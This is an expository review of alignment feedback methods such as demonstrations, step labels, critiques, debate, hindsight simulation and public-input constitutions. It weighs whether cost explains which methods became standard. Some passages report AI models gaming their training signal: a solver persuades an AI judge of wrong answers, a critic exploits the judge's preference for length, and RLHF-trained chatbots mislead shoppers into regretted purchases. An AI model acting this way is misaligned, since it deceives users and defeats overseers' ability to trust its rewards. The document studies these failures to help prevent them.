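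None of this training text needed preference labels, though a model trained on human preferences wrote much of it. The advice conversations are demonstrations, a kind of data Anthropic had dropped in 2022. Demonstrations returned once AI could write them cheaply, as the data-cost explanation predicts. But the choice among demonstrations depended on how well they worked, because plain examples of good behaviour were just as cheap to generate as examples that gave reasons, and helped much less.

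Kutasov and colleagues don't present these methods as a replacement for good reinforcement learning. They don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks reward cheating.

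## Methods that need skilled human work: demonstrations, step labels, critiques and debate

Demonstrations, step labels, written critiques and debate all require more human work than choosing between two outputs. If cost decided which methods became standard, this extra work should explain why developers used these methods less, and developers should have returned to them once AI models could do the work.

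### What counts of papers can show

Research on feedback focuses heavily on comparisons. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) survey 141 papers and describe preferences as the dominant kind of feedback for language models. They note that many people now use "RLHF" to mean learning from preferences alone. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) also list comparisons among the most common types, alongside corrections, natural language and several others.

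Counts of safety papers are less useful because their categories are broad. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) sorted 1,780 AI safety papers from before mid-July 2025 by title and abstract. They put 122 under reward modelling and inverse reinforcement learning, 78 under RLHF and AI feedback, and 29 under scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people cannot easily check). A paper could be in up to three categories, and step labels and critiques had no category of their own.

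*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) puts 31 of 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI under "enhancing human feedback", a category that includes both ordinary RLHF and debate. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) reports that "general alignment" made up 82.9% of alignment publications by 2025. Its search terms for that group include both RLHF and instruction tuning, which usually means training on demonstrations, so the figure doesn't show the share of each.

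Researchers also seem to study what developers already use. *Paper Espresso* (2026), an analysis of AI research trends, found that RLHF accounted for about 25% of reinforcement learning papers in mid-2024 and GRPO for about 65% by early 2025. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that safety research on alignment training and safeguards grew as companies released chat models.

A method may get few papers because its data is expensive, because its results were poor, or because nobody worked out how to train on the data, and the number of papers doesn't show which reason applies. Many studies don't pay for human labour. Kaufmann and colleagues note that researchers often test RLHF algorithms on simulated feedback, and a program can supply any kind of feedback for free. A method is neglected if developers use it less than its results warrant, so identifying neglected methods requires looking at their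 results.

### Inferring goals from demonstrations

The simplest way to use a demonstration is to imitate it, as InstructGPT did in its first training step. To get more out of the same data, inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward the person seems to have been pursuing, then trains a system to earn that reward. If a driver always slows down near schools, an imitator learns to do the same, but a system that inferred a concern for children might also slow down near a playground that the driver never passed.

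Kaufmann and colleagues list four difficulties with this approach:

- Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. A driver who takes the longer road may like the view, dislike the toll or not know the shorter one.
- Somebody has to be able to do the task well.
- The system struggles to outperform the person it learned from.
- People don't always behave as they would want a machine to. Someone who drives fast may still want a cautious self-driving car.

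Only the need for a capable demonstrator is really a matter of cost. The other difficulties would remain if demonstrations were free.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested whether adding demonstrations would help a system learn more from the same number of comparisons. An expert game tester recorded three to nine rounds of each of nine Atari games. The system first imitated these recordings, then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons of short clips, much as in the 2017 project. In most runs, a program used the game's score to make the comparisons in place of a person.

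With comparisons alone, the system made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, which require a lot of exploration, but demonstrations showed it where to go. Combining demonstrations with about 1,000 comparisons was enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Adding demonstrations also typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

The demonstrations ran for between 12 and 84 minutes per game, while 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours at the paper's rate of 750 an hour. Ibarz and colleagues call preferences inefficient because each comparison conveys at most one bit of information. So in this experiment, demonstrations were more useful per hour of human work, as long as the demonstrator was good. The tester played Enduro badly, and the demonstrations made results worse in that game.

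The researchers also turned demonstrations into comparisons by pairing clips of the system's early play with clips of the expert's and automatically marking the expert's as better. This produced up to 1,000 extra comparisons with no more labour. The comparisons improved results in the three games that needed the most exploration but worsened them in Breakout, where the expert had missed the best strategy.

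Much the same idea later reached language models. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, train a reward model from demonstrations alone. They start from the formula that DPO uses for the best model under a given reward. With β set to 1, its logarithm gives the log-probability of a demonstrated answer y:

log π(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x,y) − log Z(x)

The method looks for the reward that makes the demonstrated answers as probable as possible. Changing the reward model's parameters θ changes log Z(x) by the average change in r over the model's own answers, so the direction of each update is

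∇_θ r(demonstrated answer) − average of ∇_θ r(model's own answers)

Each reward update therefore raises the score of what the person wrote and lowers the score of what the model currently writes. Training alternates between updating the reward and improving the language model against it. Suppose the original model gives a demonstrated answer a probability of 20%. If that answer's reward rises by 1 and the rewards for all other answers stay the same, its probability becomes 0.2e / (0.2e + 0.8), or about 40%.

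Zeng and colleagues report better results than plain imitation on Reddit summaries and on UltraChat, a collection of conversations written by ChatGPT. Their method also beat SPIN, which pairs each demonstration with the model's own answer and trains on the pair with a loss like DPO's. They tested it only against other methods that use demonstrations alone, so the results don't show that demonstrations can replace comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning also requires repeatedly retraining the language model as the reward changes. The computing power and engineering work this takes probably held the method back more than the price of demonstrations did.

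### Step labels

To label steps, a person follows a chain of reasoning and judges each line. Any careful adult can do this for school arithmetic, but competition problems need someone who knows the mathematics. Checking the final answer against a key costs almost nothing, so step labels are worth paying for only if they work better than that check.

Two early projects came to different conclusions about whether step labels work better than feedback on final answers alone. In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training on final answers alone gave about the same rate of wrong answers as training on step labels, and needed much less labelling. But step labels, or a reward model that approximated them, mattered for getting the reasoning right. The best system made reasoning errors in 3.4% of the solutions that had a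 correct final answer, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier work.

In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which used harder competition problems. Labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, or roughly 11 steps per solution, as correct, incorrect or neutral. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these labels and scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct:

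score = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n

Ten steps at 99% each multiply to a score of 0.90. If one of them drops to 20%, the score falls to 0.18, so a single doubtful step can give a long solution a low score.

For each test problem, a language model wrote up to 1,860 solutions and a reward model picked one. The chosen solution was correct for 78.2% of problems when the reward model was trained on step labels, and for 72.4% when it was trained on final answers. Taking the most common answer instead was correct for 69.6%. Lightman and colleagues attributed the difference from DeepMind's result to a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. They used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the language model, so their result is weaker evidence about step labels as a training reward.

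Step labels soon became much cheaper. Math-Shepherd, a method that Peiyi Wang and colleagues introduced in December 2023, replaces the labeller with repeated attempts:

1. A model starts from a partial solution and finishes it several times.
2. A program checks each final answer against the key.
3. The latest step gets a good label if any attempt succeeds or, in another version, a score equal to the share that succeed.

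If six of eight attempts to finish a solution succeed after step 2 and none succeed after step 3, the mistake is probably in step 3. Labels made this way are imperfect, because a model can recover from a bad step or fail to finish from a good one. Training with them still raised a small Mistral model's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%.

Researchers from DeepSeek had worked on Math-Shepherd, yet the company decided against step-level reward models for R1 in January 2025. The company said that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels are difficult to collect at scale. It also had the same concerns about exploitation and retraining as with other reward models. DeepSeek found step-level models useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search, but not useful enough to justify the expense.

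That list includes human labour, but DeepSeek already had a way to avoid it. Cost probably limited step labels until late 2023, and after that the main obstacle was how well rewarding correct final answers worked. Automatic step labels also need an answer key, so they became cheap in the fields that needed them least, where final answers could be checked and rewarded directly. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the evidence for step-level reward models still comes mainly from mathematics and code, while open-ended work by agents often lacks such labels.

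### Written critiques

A comparison records which of two summaries is better, while a critique can explain what is wrong with the other, such as leaving out why a couple separated. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) reports that labellers took only about three times as long to give feedback in words as to state a preference. At Lambert's lowest price of about $1 for a comparison, that suggests a critique would cost roughly $3, which a large company could easily afford.

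It is less obvious how to train on one. The Bradley-Terry loss needs a winner and a loser, and a paragraph of criticism supplies neither. Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues found a way around this by having the model act on the criticism:

1. A person writes feedback on the model's answer.
2. The model writes several revised answers, using the feedback.
3. Another model picks the revision that follows the feedback best.
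4. The original model learns to produce that revision from the prompt alone.

In 2023 experiments on summaries, training on revisions worked better than training on human-written summaries. Combining training on revisions with a reward model learned from comparisons worked better than either method alone and produced summaries about as good as human ones.

The procedure only works if the model can understand criticism. In a 2022 experiment, the same group found that only models with about 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, incorporated feedback accurately. The researchers who developed RLHF between 2017 and 2019 had no models that large, so technical difficulty explains their reliance on choices better than price does. It explains OpenAI's work after GPT-3 less well.

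OpenAI mostly used critiques to help people judge model outputs. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues trained models to criticise summaries, and labellers who read the criticisms found about 50% more flaws. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues introduced CriticGPT, which reviews code. They had contractors insert bugs into code ChatGPT had written and describe each bug as a reviewer would. CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than paid human reviewers did. For ChatGPT's own mistakes, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported problems that did not exist, though less often when a person worked with it.

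CriticGPT learned to write critiques through RLHF, from contractors' judgements of which critiques were better. Standard comparisons had displaced critiques as a form of feedback, but here they helped to make critiques cheap to produce.

### Breaking a task into parts

Some work takes too long to judge as a whole. To compare two summaries of a novel, a labeller would first have to read the novel. Task decomposition divides the work into pieces that a person can check.

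In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise books. The model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary remained. Labellers wrote and compared summaries at each level, so they never had to work from a very long text. People who had read the books gave roughly 5% of the final summaries 6 out of 7, about the average for a human summary, and gave about 15% of them 5 out of 7. Many summaries read like lists of events, perhaps because no stage dealt with the whole story.

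The project also came closer than earlier ones to a fair test of comparisons against demonstrations. Comparisons took about a third as long to collect as demonstrations. After the first 10,000 to 20,000 demonstrations, additional comparisons improved the model's summaries much more than additional demonstrations did.

A more ambitious proposal, iterated distillation and amplification, repeats the process with increasingly capable models. A person works with many copies of a trusted AI system, and a new system learns to imitate what they achieve together. Copies of the new system then assist the person in the next round. Delaney and colleagues judged in 2024 that both this method and debate were too early in development to help with products. The obstacle to decomposition seems to be technical, since someone has to divide a task into parts that make sense separately and still combine into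 a good result.

### Debate with human and AI judges

In a debate, two AI models defend opposing answers and a judge decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise systems that know more than their judges. They hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than exposing one, so that honest arguments would tend to win. The judge would need to follow the argument but not solve the problem.

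The early evidence for debate depended heavily on what the judge could see. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a story that the judge could not read. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88% and that of AI judges from 48% to 76%. But the debaters could quote the story, so the judges may have benefited more from the quotations than from the arguments.

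Another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton at Google DeepMind, used AI judges and included mathematics, code and logic problems with no text hidden from the judge. Debate generally beat consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer that may be wrong. On the problems without hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

Human judges did benefit in a larger experiment from October 2026. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 decisions about unfamiliar science and technology. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

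| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Individual judges improved a lot, but they still ended only somewhat above the 50% expected from guessing. A reward that is wrong about 42% of the time would be a poor basis for training. Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance, though AI judges gained little in most of the other settings too.

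Reading time doesn't seem to be the main problem. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, so a debate was about 600 words long, which most people can read in a few minutes. Labellers on OpenAI's 2020 summary project probably spent nearly two minutes on each comparison.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest why results with AI judges are mixed. They tested five pairs of models on code and logic problems, with the weaker model in each pair as judge. In three pairs, the judge's verdicts were better with debate than with consultancy, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives correct and incorrect answers equal weight. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise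 its objections instead of checking them.

A single critique provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. For this kind of problem, debate may add little to a written critique. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has models work together, instead of arguing, to reduce a disagreement to a simpler point that a weak judge can check.

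### Training with debate

Most of these experiments tested whether debate helps a judge, and few used the judge's verdicts to train a model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained on the verdicts in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). A Gemini model solved mathematics problems, a critic with the same weights attacked the solutions, and a weaker Gemini model voted eight times on whether each solution was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remainder, so six votes for the solver gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

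When the solver trained without a critic, it learned to persuade the judge of wrong answers, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked slightly higher and stayed near its peak much longer.

| Reward during training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of what training lost by using an AI judge instead of an answer key, calculated as (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6). Kenton and colleagues rightly consider the lasting accuracy more important than the two-point gain, because without an answer key, a developer wouldn't know when to stop training.

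The critic could also exploit the judge's preference for length. In early runs, it won almost every time by writing longer and longer objections. The researchers had to limit objections to between 50 and 150 words, which they acknowledge also prevents some useful explanations. Training was slower too, because half of it went to the critic. The experiment needed no human judgements, so labour costs could not have delayed it. It did need models capable enough to criticise one another and a good deal of engineering to keep the contest balanced.

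*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no recorded case of a leading laboratory using debate or similar scalable oversight protocols in production. Companies don't publish everything they do, but they have described their use of AI judges and automatic checks in some detail.

### Which methods revived

By 2026, AI models could supply data for all these methods. The effect on their use varied a good deal.

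| Method | Human work | Best result | Main obstacle | Since models could do the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations | Do the task; about three times as long as a comparison for book summaries | Halved human time on Atari when combined with comparisons | Cost, and weaker results than comparisons | Revived widely |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | The same demonstrations | Beat plain imitation on summaries and chat | Technical difficulty | Small research projects |
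| Step labels | Judge about 11 steps per solution | 78.2% on competition problems, against 72.4% | Cost until 2023, then little advantage in training | Used for ranking answers; DeepSeek rejected them for training |
| Written critiques | Explain a fault; about three times as long as a comparison | Human-level summaries when combined with comparisons | Technical difficulty | Revived, mostly with AI critics |
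| Task decomposition | Judge short pieces | 5% of book summaries matched the human average | Technical difficulty | No clear revival |
| Debate | Read about 600 words and judge | Recovered 45% of the gap to an answer key | Mixed results | Active research, no documented use in products |

Demonstrations fit the cost explanation best. Developers such as the Allen Institute for AI now get most of theirs from AI models. Critiques also came back once models could write them, starting with the self-criticism in *Constitutional AI*. But better models made critiques cheaper and also made it possible to learn from them, so the revival doesn't show whether cost or the technical obstacle had mattered more.

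Step labels are the strongest evidence against cost as the explanation for which methods became standard, because their price fell sharply and a company that knew how to make them still chose a simpler reward. Human-written critiques are the most likely of these methods to have been neglected. By 2023 they had produced strong results, with each critique taking about three times as much labour as a comparison, but there is little sign that large developers seriously tried them as a main training signal. However, those results come mostly from summarization tasks, and nobody has shown that critiques would have worked as well across the range of requests a chatbot receives.

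## Methods that need knowledge of users' lives and the public's values

People who judge an answer right after reading it don't know how it will turn out for the user. They may also change their minds after thinking the question over or hearing other views. More skilled labellers can't fix this. An expert can find the error in a proof, but can't tell whether someone who follows a chatbot's advice to leave a job will be glad a year later.

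In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe the preference labels used in RLHF as "cheap to collect and easy to optimize", and argue that they favour agreement and reassurance over what helps people later. Cheapness and ease of optimisation are separate advantages, because even a free record of how users' lives went would be little use to a developer who didn't know how to train on it.

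### Judging advice after its consequences

Ordinary RLHF can teach a model to mislead people, as Liang, Hu and colleagues argue in *RLHS* (2025). Someone who rates shopping advice before using the product has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that prediction. If U is the benefit the user eventually gets, the paper distinguishes two averages:

- foresight value = the average of U, given what the user now believes
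- hindsight value = the average of U, given what a separate simulation predicts

A chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the user too optimistic. This doesn't work for the hindsight value, because the simulation of what happens next, though it may contain errors, doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims.

The method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), works like this in a simulated shop:

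1. The chatbot sees three products with their prices and eight features each. An AI model plays a customer who needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and has to ask the chatbot about it.
2. The customer buys a product or leaves.
3. The simulation reveals whether the purchase has the feature.
4. The AI model compares two such visits and picks the better one.

For the RLHF version, the researchers left out the third step. They collected 11,000 comparisons for each of three tasks (shopping, choosing restaurants and choosing courses) without paid labellers. They then trained small Llama models on these comparisons with standard methods, including DPO, so hindsight required no new loss function.

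The researchers scored each shopping decision as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the required feature. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable television cost $400 scored 0.8. As training on immediate feedback continued, simulated customers became more satisfied while their scores fell below zero.

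Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other.

| Result | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

A developer who asked only for immediate ratings would have thought the two chatbots equally good. This is strong evidence that such ratings can mislead when users can't check what they are told. But the shop is an unusually easy case to simulate, because a table of product features already contains the outcome. Nobody has a similar table for whether a couple should move in together, and a model trained on a simulation of that decision would learn the simulation's mistakes. The harder problem for RLHS is simulating people's lives accurately enough. Labelling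 costs can't be what holds it back, since its labels were as cheap as any other AI feedback.

### What it takes to follow real users

Developers could follow real people instead. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI that shows some of what this takes. The researchers enrolled 2,539 American adults, of whom only 981 finished, and asked them to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants answered short daily surveys and longer weekly ones about loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

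They were each paid $100, about $98,000 in total, which is a fifth of what Lambert counts as a small contract for comparisons. If someone bought as many of these month-long records as OpenAI bought comparisons for its 2020 summarising project, they would cost about $6.5 million, which a leading company could afford but most university groups could not.

It is less clear that the company could learn much from the records. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages, roughly 300 each, and a loneliness score at the end of the month doesn't show which messages affected it. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. The effects were also tiny. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, people who used voice ended up 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than those who used text, on a scale from 1 to 4. At the start, individual scores typically differed from the average by 0.77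 points.

Causes were hard to establish even in a randomised trial. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but they had chosen how long to use it, so something else in their lives could explain both the heavier use and these outcomes. On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the holidays or the season might have caused the change.

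Privacy is another obstacle. The participants had agreed to share their conversations, and OpenAI removed identifying details before passing them to MIT. A company that wanted outcome data from ordinary users would have to keep asking them about their health, relationships and state of mind, and link their replies to what they had typed. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) proposes collecting people's later reflections together with privacy-protected records of their behaviour. This might make the data more acceptable to collect, but would not identify which of the model's answers had helped.

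### Systems trained on delayed outcomes in 2026

Training on delayed outcomes is easier in a simulated business, where nobody's privacy is at stake and the accounts record exactly what happened. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) had AI models buy stock for a food wholesaler over 90 simulated days. If the wholesaler delivers too little, its customers reduce their orders weeks later. The model can help prevent this by covering shortages with emergency supplies, but they cost about 2.5 times the usual price.

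The simulator can restart from any morning with a different decision to show what difference that decision made, which nobody can do with a user's life. The researchers trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, by having it continue from mornings in other models' recorded runs, then tested it on a business it had not seen. Given the same instructions, the model withdrew protection from customers 5.8 times per 90-day run before training and 1.0 times after. The share of runs that lost more than $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%.

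Average profit rose by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the increase could be due to chance. The final system still lost $4,495 on average. The model consistently protected customers but still ordered too little stock early on, so it had come to depend on expensive emergency supplies. The lesson was not easy to learn even though outcomes were free and perfectly recorded.

Companies with real users mostly train on something that predicts the outcome they want. *GenRec* (2026) describes a Netflix system for ranking recommendations that is meant to increase long-term satisfaction. Because the long-term measures are "noisy and delayed", Netflix uses reward models that estimate how strongly each kind of immediate engagement is associated with later outcomes. It then gives the more promising kinds more weight in training. Netflix chose this method partly for its low cost. *Long-term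 User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) takes a similar approach to recommending Pins, the images that people save on Pinterest. Its ideal target is whether a user comes back within a set period, which it estimates from what the user does after a recommendation.

These systems use longer-term signals than clicks, but they still infer benefit from engagement. Anderson and colleagues point out that a chatbot user may benefit most from needing the chatbot less, while the company earns more from subscriptions and usage fees when users need it more. This incentive would discourage a company from training on well-being even if the data were free.

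Education should be one of the easier fields, because schools already test what students know. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in British schools that randomly gave students either written hints or live tutoring in mathematics. The tutor was either a person or LearnLM, Google's tutoring model, supervised by a person. The trial used students' learning to evaluate LearnLM, not to train it. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviews such research and finds that AI tutors can help, but that few studies check whether students remember the material later or can apply it elsewhere.

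A developer with good outcome data would still have to decide what to aim for. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Anderson et al., 2026) argues that anyone who trains for long-term benefit must specify whose welfare counts, over what period and by whose values. A chatbot that overrules users' requests because it predicts they will be happier is paternalistic, even if the prediction is right. The paper therefore proposes making such training an optional mode, in which users choose whether the assistant simply does the task, thinks it through with them or challenges them.

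Academic groups seldom use real outcomes, probably because follow-up is expensive. Large companies seem to be held back more by the lack of an established way to trace an outcome back to an answer, and by weak commercial incentives.

### Turning public votes into training principles

The public's considered views are easier to collect than outcomes because nobody has to wait for them. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,002 American adults how an AI chatbot should behave. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) write in *Collective Constitutional AI* that the resulting language model is, to their knowledge, the first trained on principles from the public.

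The participants were representative of the country in age, gender, income and region, except that the researchers excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people propose statements and vote on one another's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates and unusable entries, 275 statements remained.

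The researchers wanted statements with support across the sample, not just from a majority. Software sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted, and each statement received a score:

score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

Suppose 99% of group A and 60% of group B agree with a statement. If group A is twice as large, 86% of all participants agree, but the score is only 0.59. The cut-off was about 0.72, so the statement would fail.

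Huang and colleagues chose the cut-off to match the 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, because they thought their training software was more likely to work on a list of similar length. They then reworded the statements as instructions to an AI judge. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Training followed the method in *Constitutional AI*, with an AI model comparing answers. As a control, they trained a second model in the same way on Anthropic's own principles.

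About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version emphasized impartiality and access for disabled people more. The model trained on it showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did about equally well in mathematics and language. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the control model refused to answer. Raters noticed little difference in how helpful or harmless the two models were.

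The researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution, and no procedure for settling conflicts between principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the project as a step toward more democratic alignment, but objects that it amounts to a kind of majority rule. The scoring formula partly addresses this objection because either group can block a statement, but a small minority within a group still has little influence. Participants also voted on statements without debating them, so they might not endorse the results after discussion.

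A likely reason this method isn't standard is that a company using it has to let outsiders choose some of its product's rules. Cost and technical difficulty are poor explanations, because the project needed fewer votes than OpenAI's 2020 project needed comparisons, and the training procedure already existed.

### Feedback from people born in 75 countries

Developers can also bring in public values by collecting ordinary feedback from a wider range of people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They first described their values and wrote instructions for an ideal AI model. In the conversations, they chose the topics, many of them personal or controversial, rated up to four answers at a time on a sliding scale, and explained what they liked or disliked.

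Participants earned £9 an hour for about 70 minutes' work, or about £15,750 in total, which is 23 pence for each of the 68,371 ratings. The total excludes recruitment fees and the researchers' time, but is still cheap for human feedback. The sample remained disproportionately white, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English.

Kirk and colleagues chose ratings for PRISM partly because ratings can be converted into rankings, but not the reverse. The data therefore fits standard pairwise training, and Liu, Shi and Sun use it as their running example. PRISM is a dataset, so it did not change any model. Kirk and colleagues used it to study which topics different people raise, which models they prefer, and how the choice of whom to ask affects who benefits.

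Deciding what to do when people disagree is harder. Participants disagreed even about how important it is for a model to share their values, with ratings that averaged 54 out of 100 and varied widely. An ordinary reward model would blend such differences into one score. Developers already know how to train on data from samples like this one, and cost doesn't explain why they haven't all switched to them, but they have no agreed way to combine conflicting views.

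### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, criticise Collective Constitutional AI for gathering vague comments such as "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing", which offer little help with a question about abortion. They also object that RLHF relies on a few paid labellers, whose influence on any particular answer is almost impossible to trace.

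Their alternative starts from the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as the criteria people use in making choices, other than merely practical ones. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might want a place that is open that day and quiet enough for a real conversation. Only the wish for quiet reflects a value, because it concerns what the person cares about in the friendship.

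A chatbot interviewed a representative sample of 500 Americans about three difficult requests for advice. It summarised what each person thought important on a "values card". On abortion, one card might be about helping a woman make her own choice, and another about helping her find someone with more life experience. Participants then judged which of two cards was wiser for the situation. These judgements form a "moral graph", a network in which each link points from one value to another judged wiser in a given situation.

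About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and the same share thought the graph was fair even if their own value had not come out as the wisest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often rose to the top, although the researchers had not told anyone to treat these women as experts. This is some evidence that people will defer to relevant experience when asked which value is wiser instead of which answer they like.

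The researchers left training for future work. The lack of a training method explains this approach's limited use better than cost does, since a chatbot can conduct interviews cheaply. Such a method may not be very hard to develop, because "this value is wiser than that one" is a pairwise comparison. A developer could fit Bradley-Terry scores to the values for each situation and give the highest-scoring ones to an AI judge as principles. It is unknown whether the resulting model would give wiser advice.

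### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment*, published in August 2025, describes a similar effort. OpenAI had already mentioned pilot studies with about 1,000 people in a post about the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. For the work published in August, it recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. Each person reviewed five to 20 prompts, ranked four answers to each, explained the ranking, and scored and wrote criteria for a good answer.

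OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI then looked for changes to the Model Spec that would reduce the disagreement. An AI model proposed changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the public's. Separately, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, which was slower but caught subtleties that the automated approach missed, such as how people wanted a model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent.

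OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest on principle or as impractical. It announced the results before the changes took effect, so it had not measured how they altered its models. It also did not ask participants whether the proposed rules matched what they had meant. OpenAI acknowledges that people judged each answer without weighing wider risks such as mass political persuasion.

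Cost is a weak explanation for the survey's limited role, because OpenAI could afford more surveys like this one and says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in the work. The company kept the final decision, and turning 1,000 people's rankings into a general rule still depends heavily on interpretation.

### Are preferences the wrong target?

All four projects ask better questions or ask more people. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, make the more radical argument that alignment should not aim at satisfying preferences at all. They begin with the usual model of human choice, in which the probability of choosing option c is

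P(c) ∝ e^(β × expected U(c))

Here U is how much the person values the result and β is how reliably they choose what they value. If β is zero, they choose at random. With two options and β set to 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

Tan and colleagues object that people make systematic mistakes, which the formula treats as random noise. They also cite research showing that choices alone can't rule out the absurd possibility that people are trying to frustrate their own preferences. This is because reversing the signs of both β and U leaves all of the formula's predictions the same.

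Their deeper objection is that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that some values have no common scale. A labeller may be unable to say whether honesty matters more than kindness in an answer to a grieving parent, and a forced choice hides this. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that using AI changes people's preferences, so a system could score well by shaping what people want. Measuring outcomes has the same problem, since a user who reports being satisfied a year later may have been persuaded to want less.

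Tan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. A client might prefer an accountant who hides income, for example, but the standards of good accounting forbid it. Tan and colleagues still see a place for learning rewards from preferences in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value against another.

One reply is that researchers can at least measure pairwise data. Liu, Shi and Sun describe comparisons as a scalable signal and treat noise and disagreement among annotators as statistical problems. Nobody has a comparable measure of how well a model meets the standard of a good assistant. PRISM also shows that researchers can collect pairwise data at a modest price from a much wider range of people than the 40 or so contractors who worked on InstructGPT.

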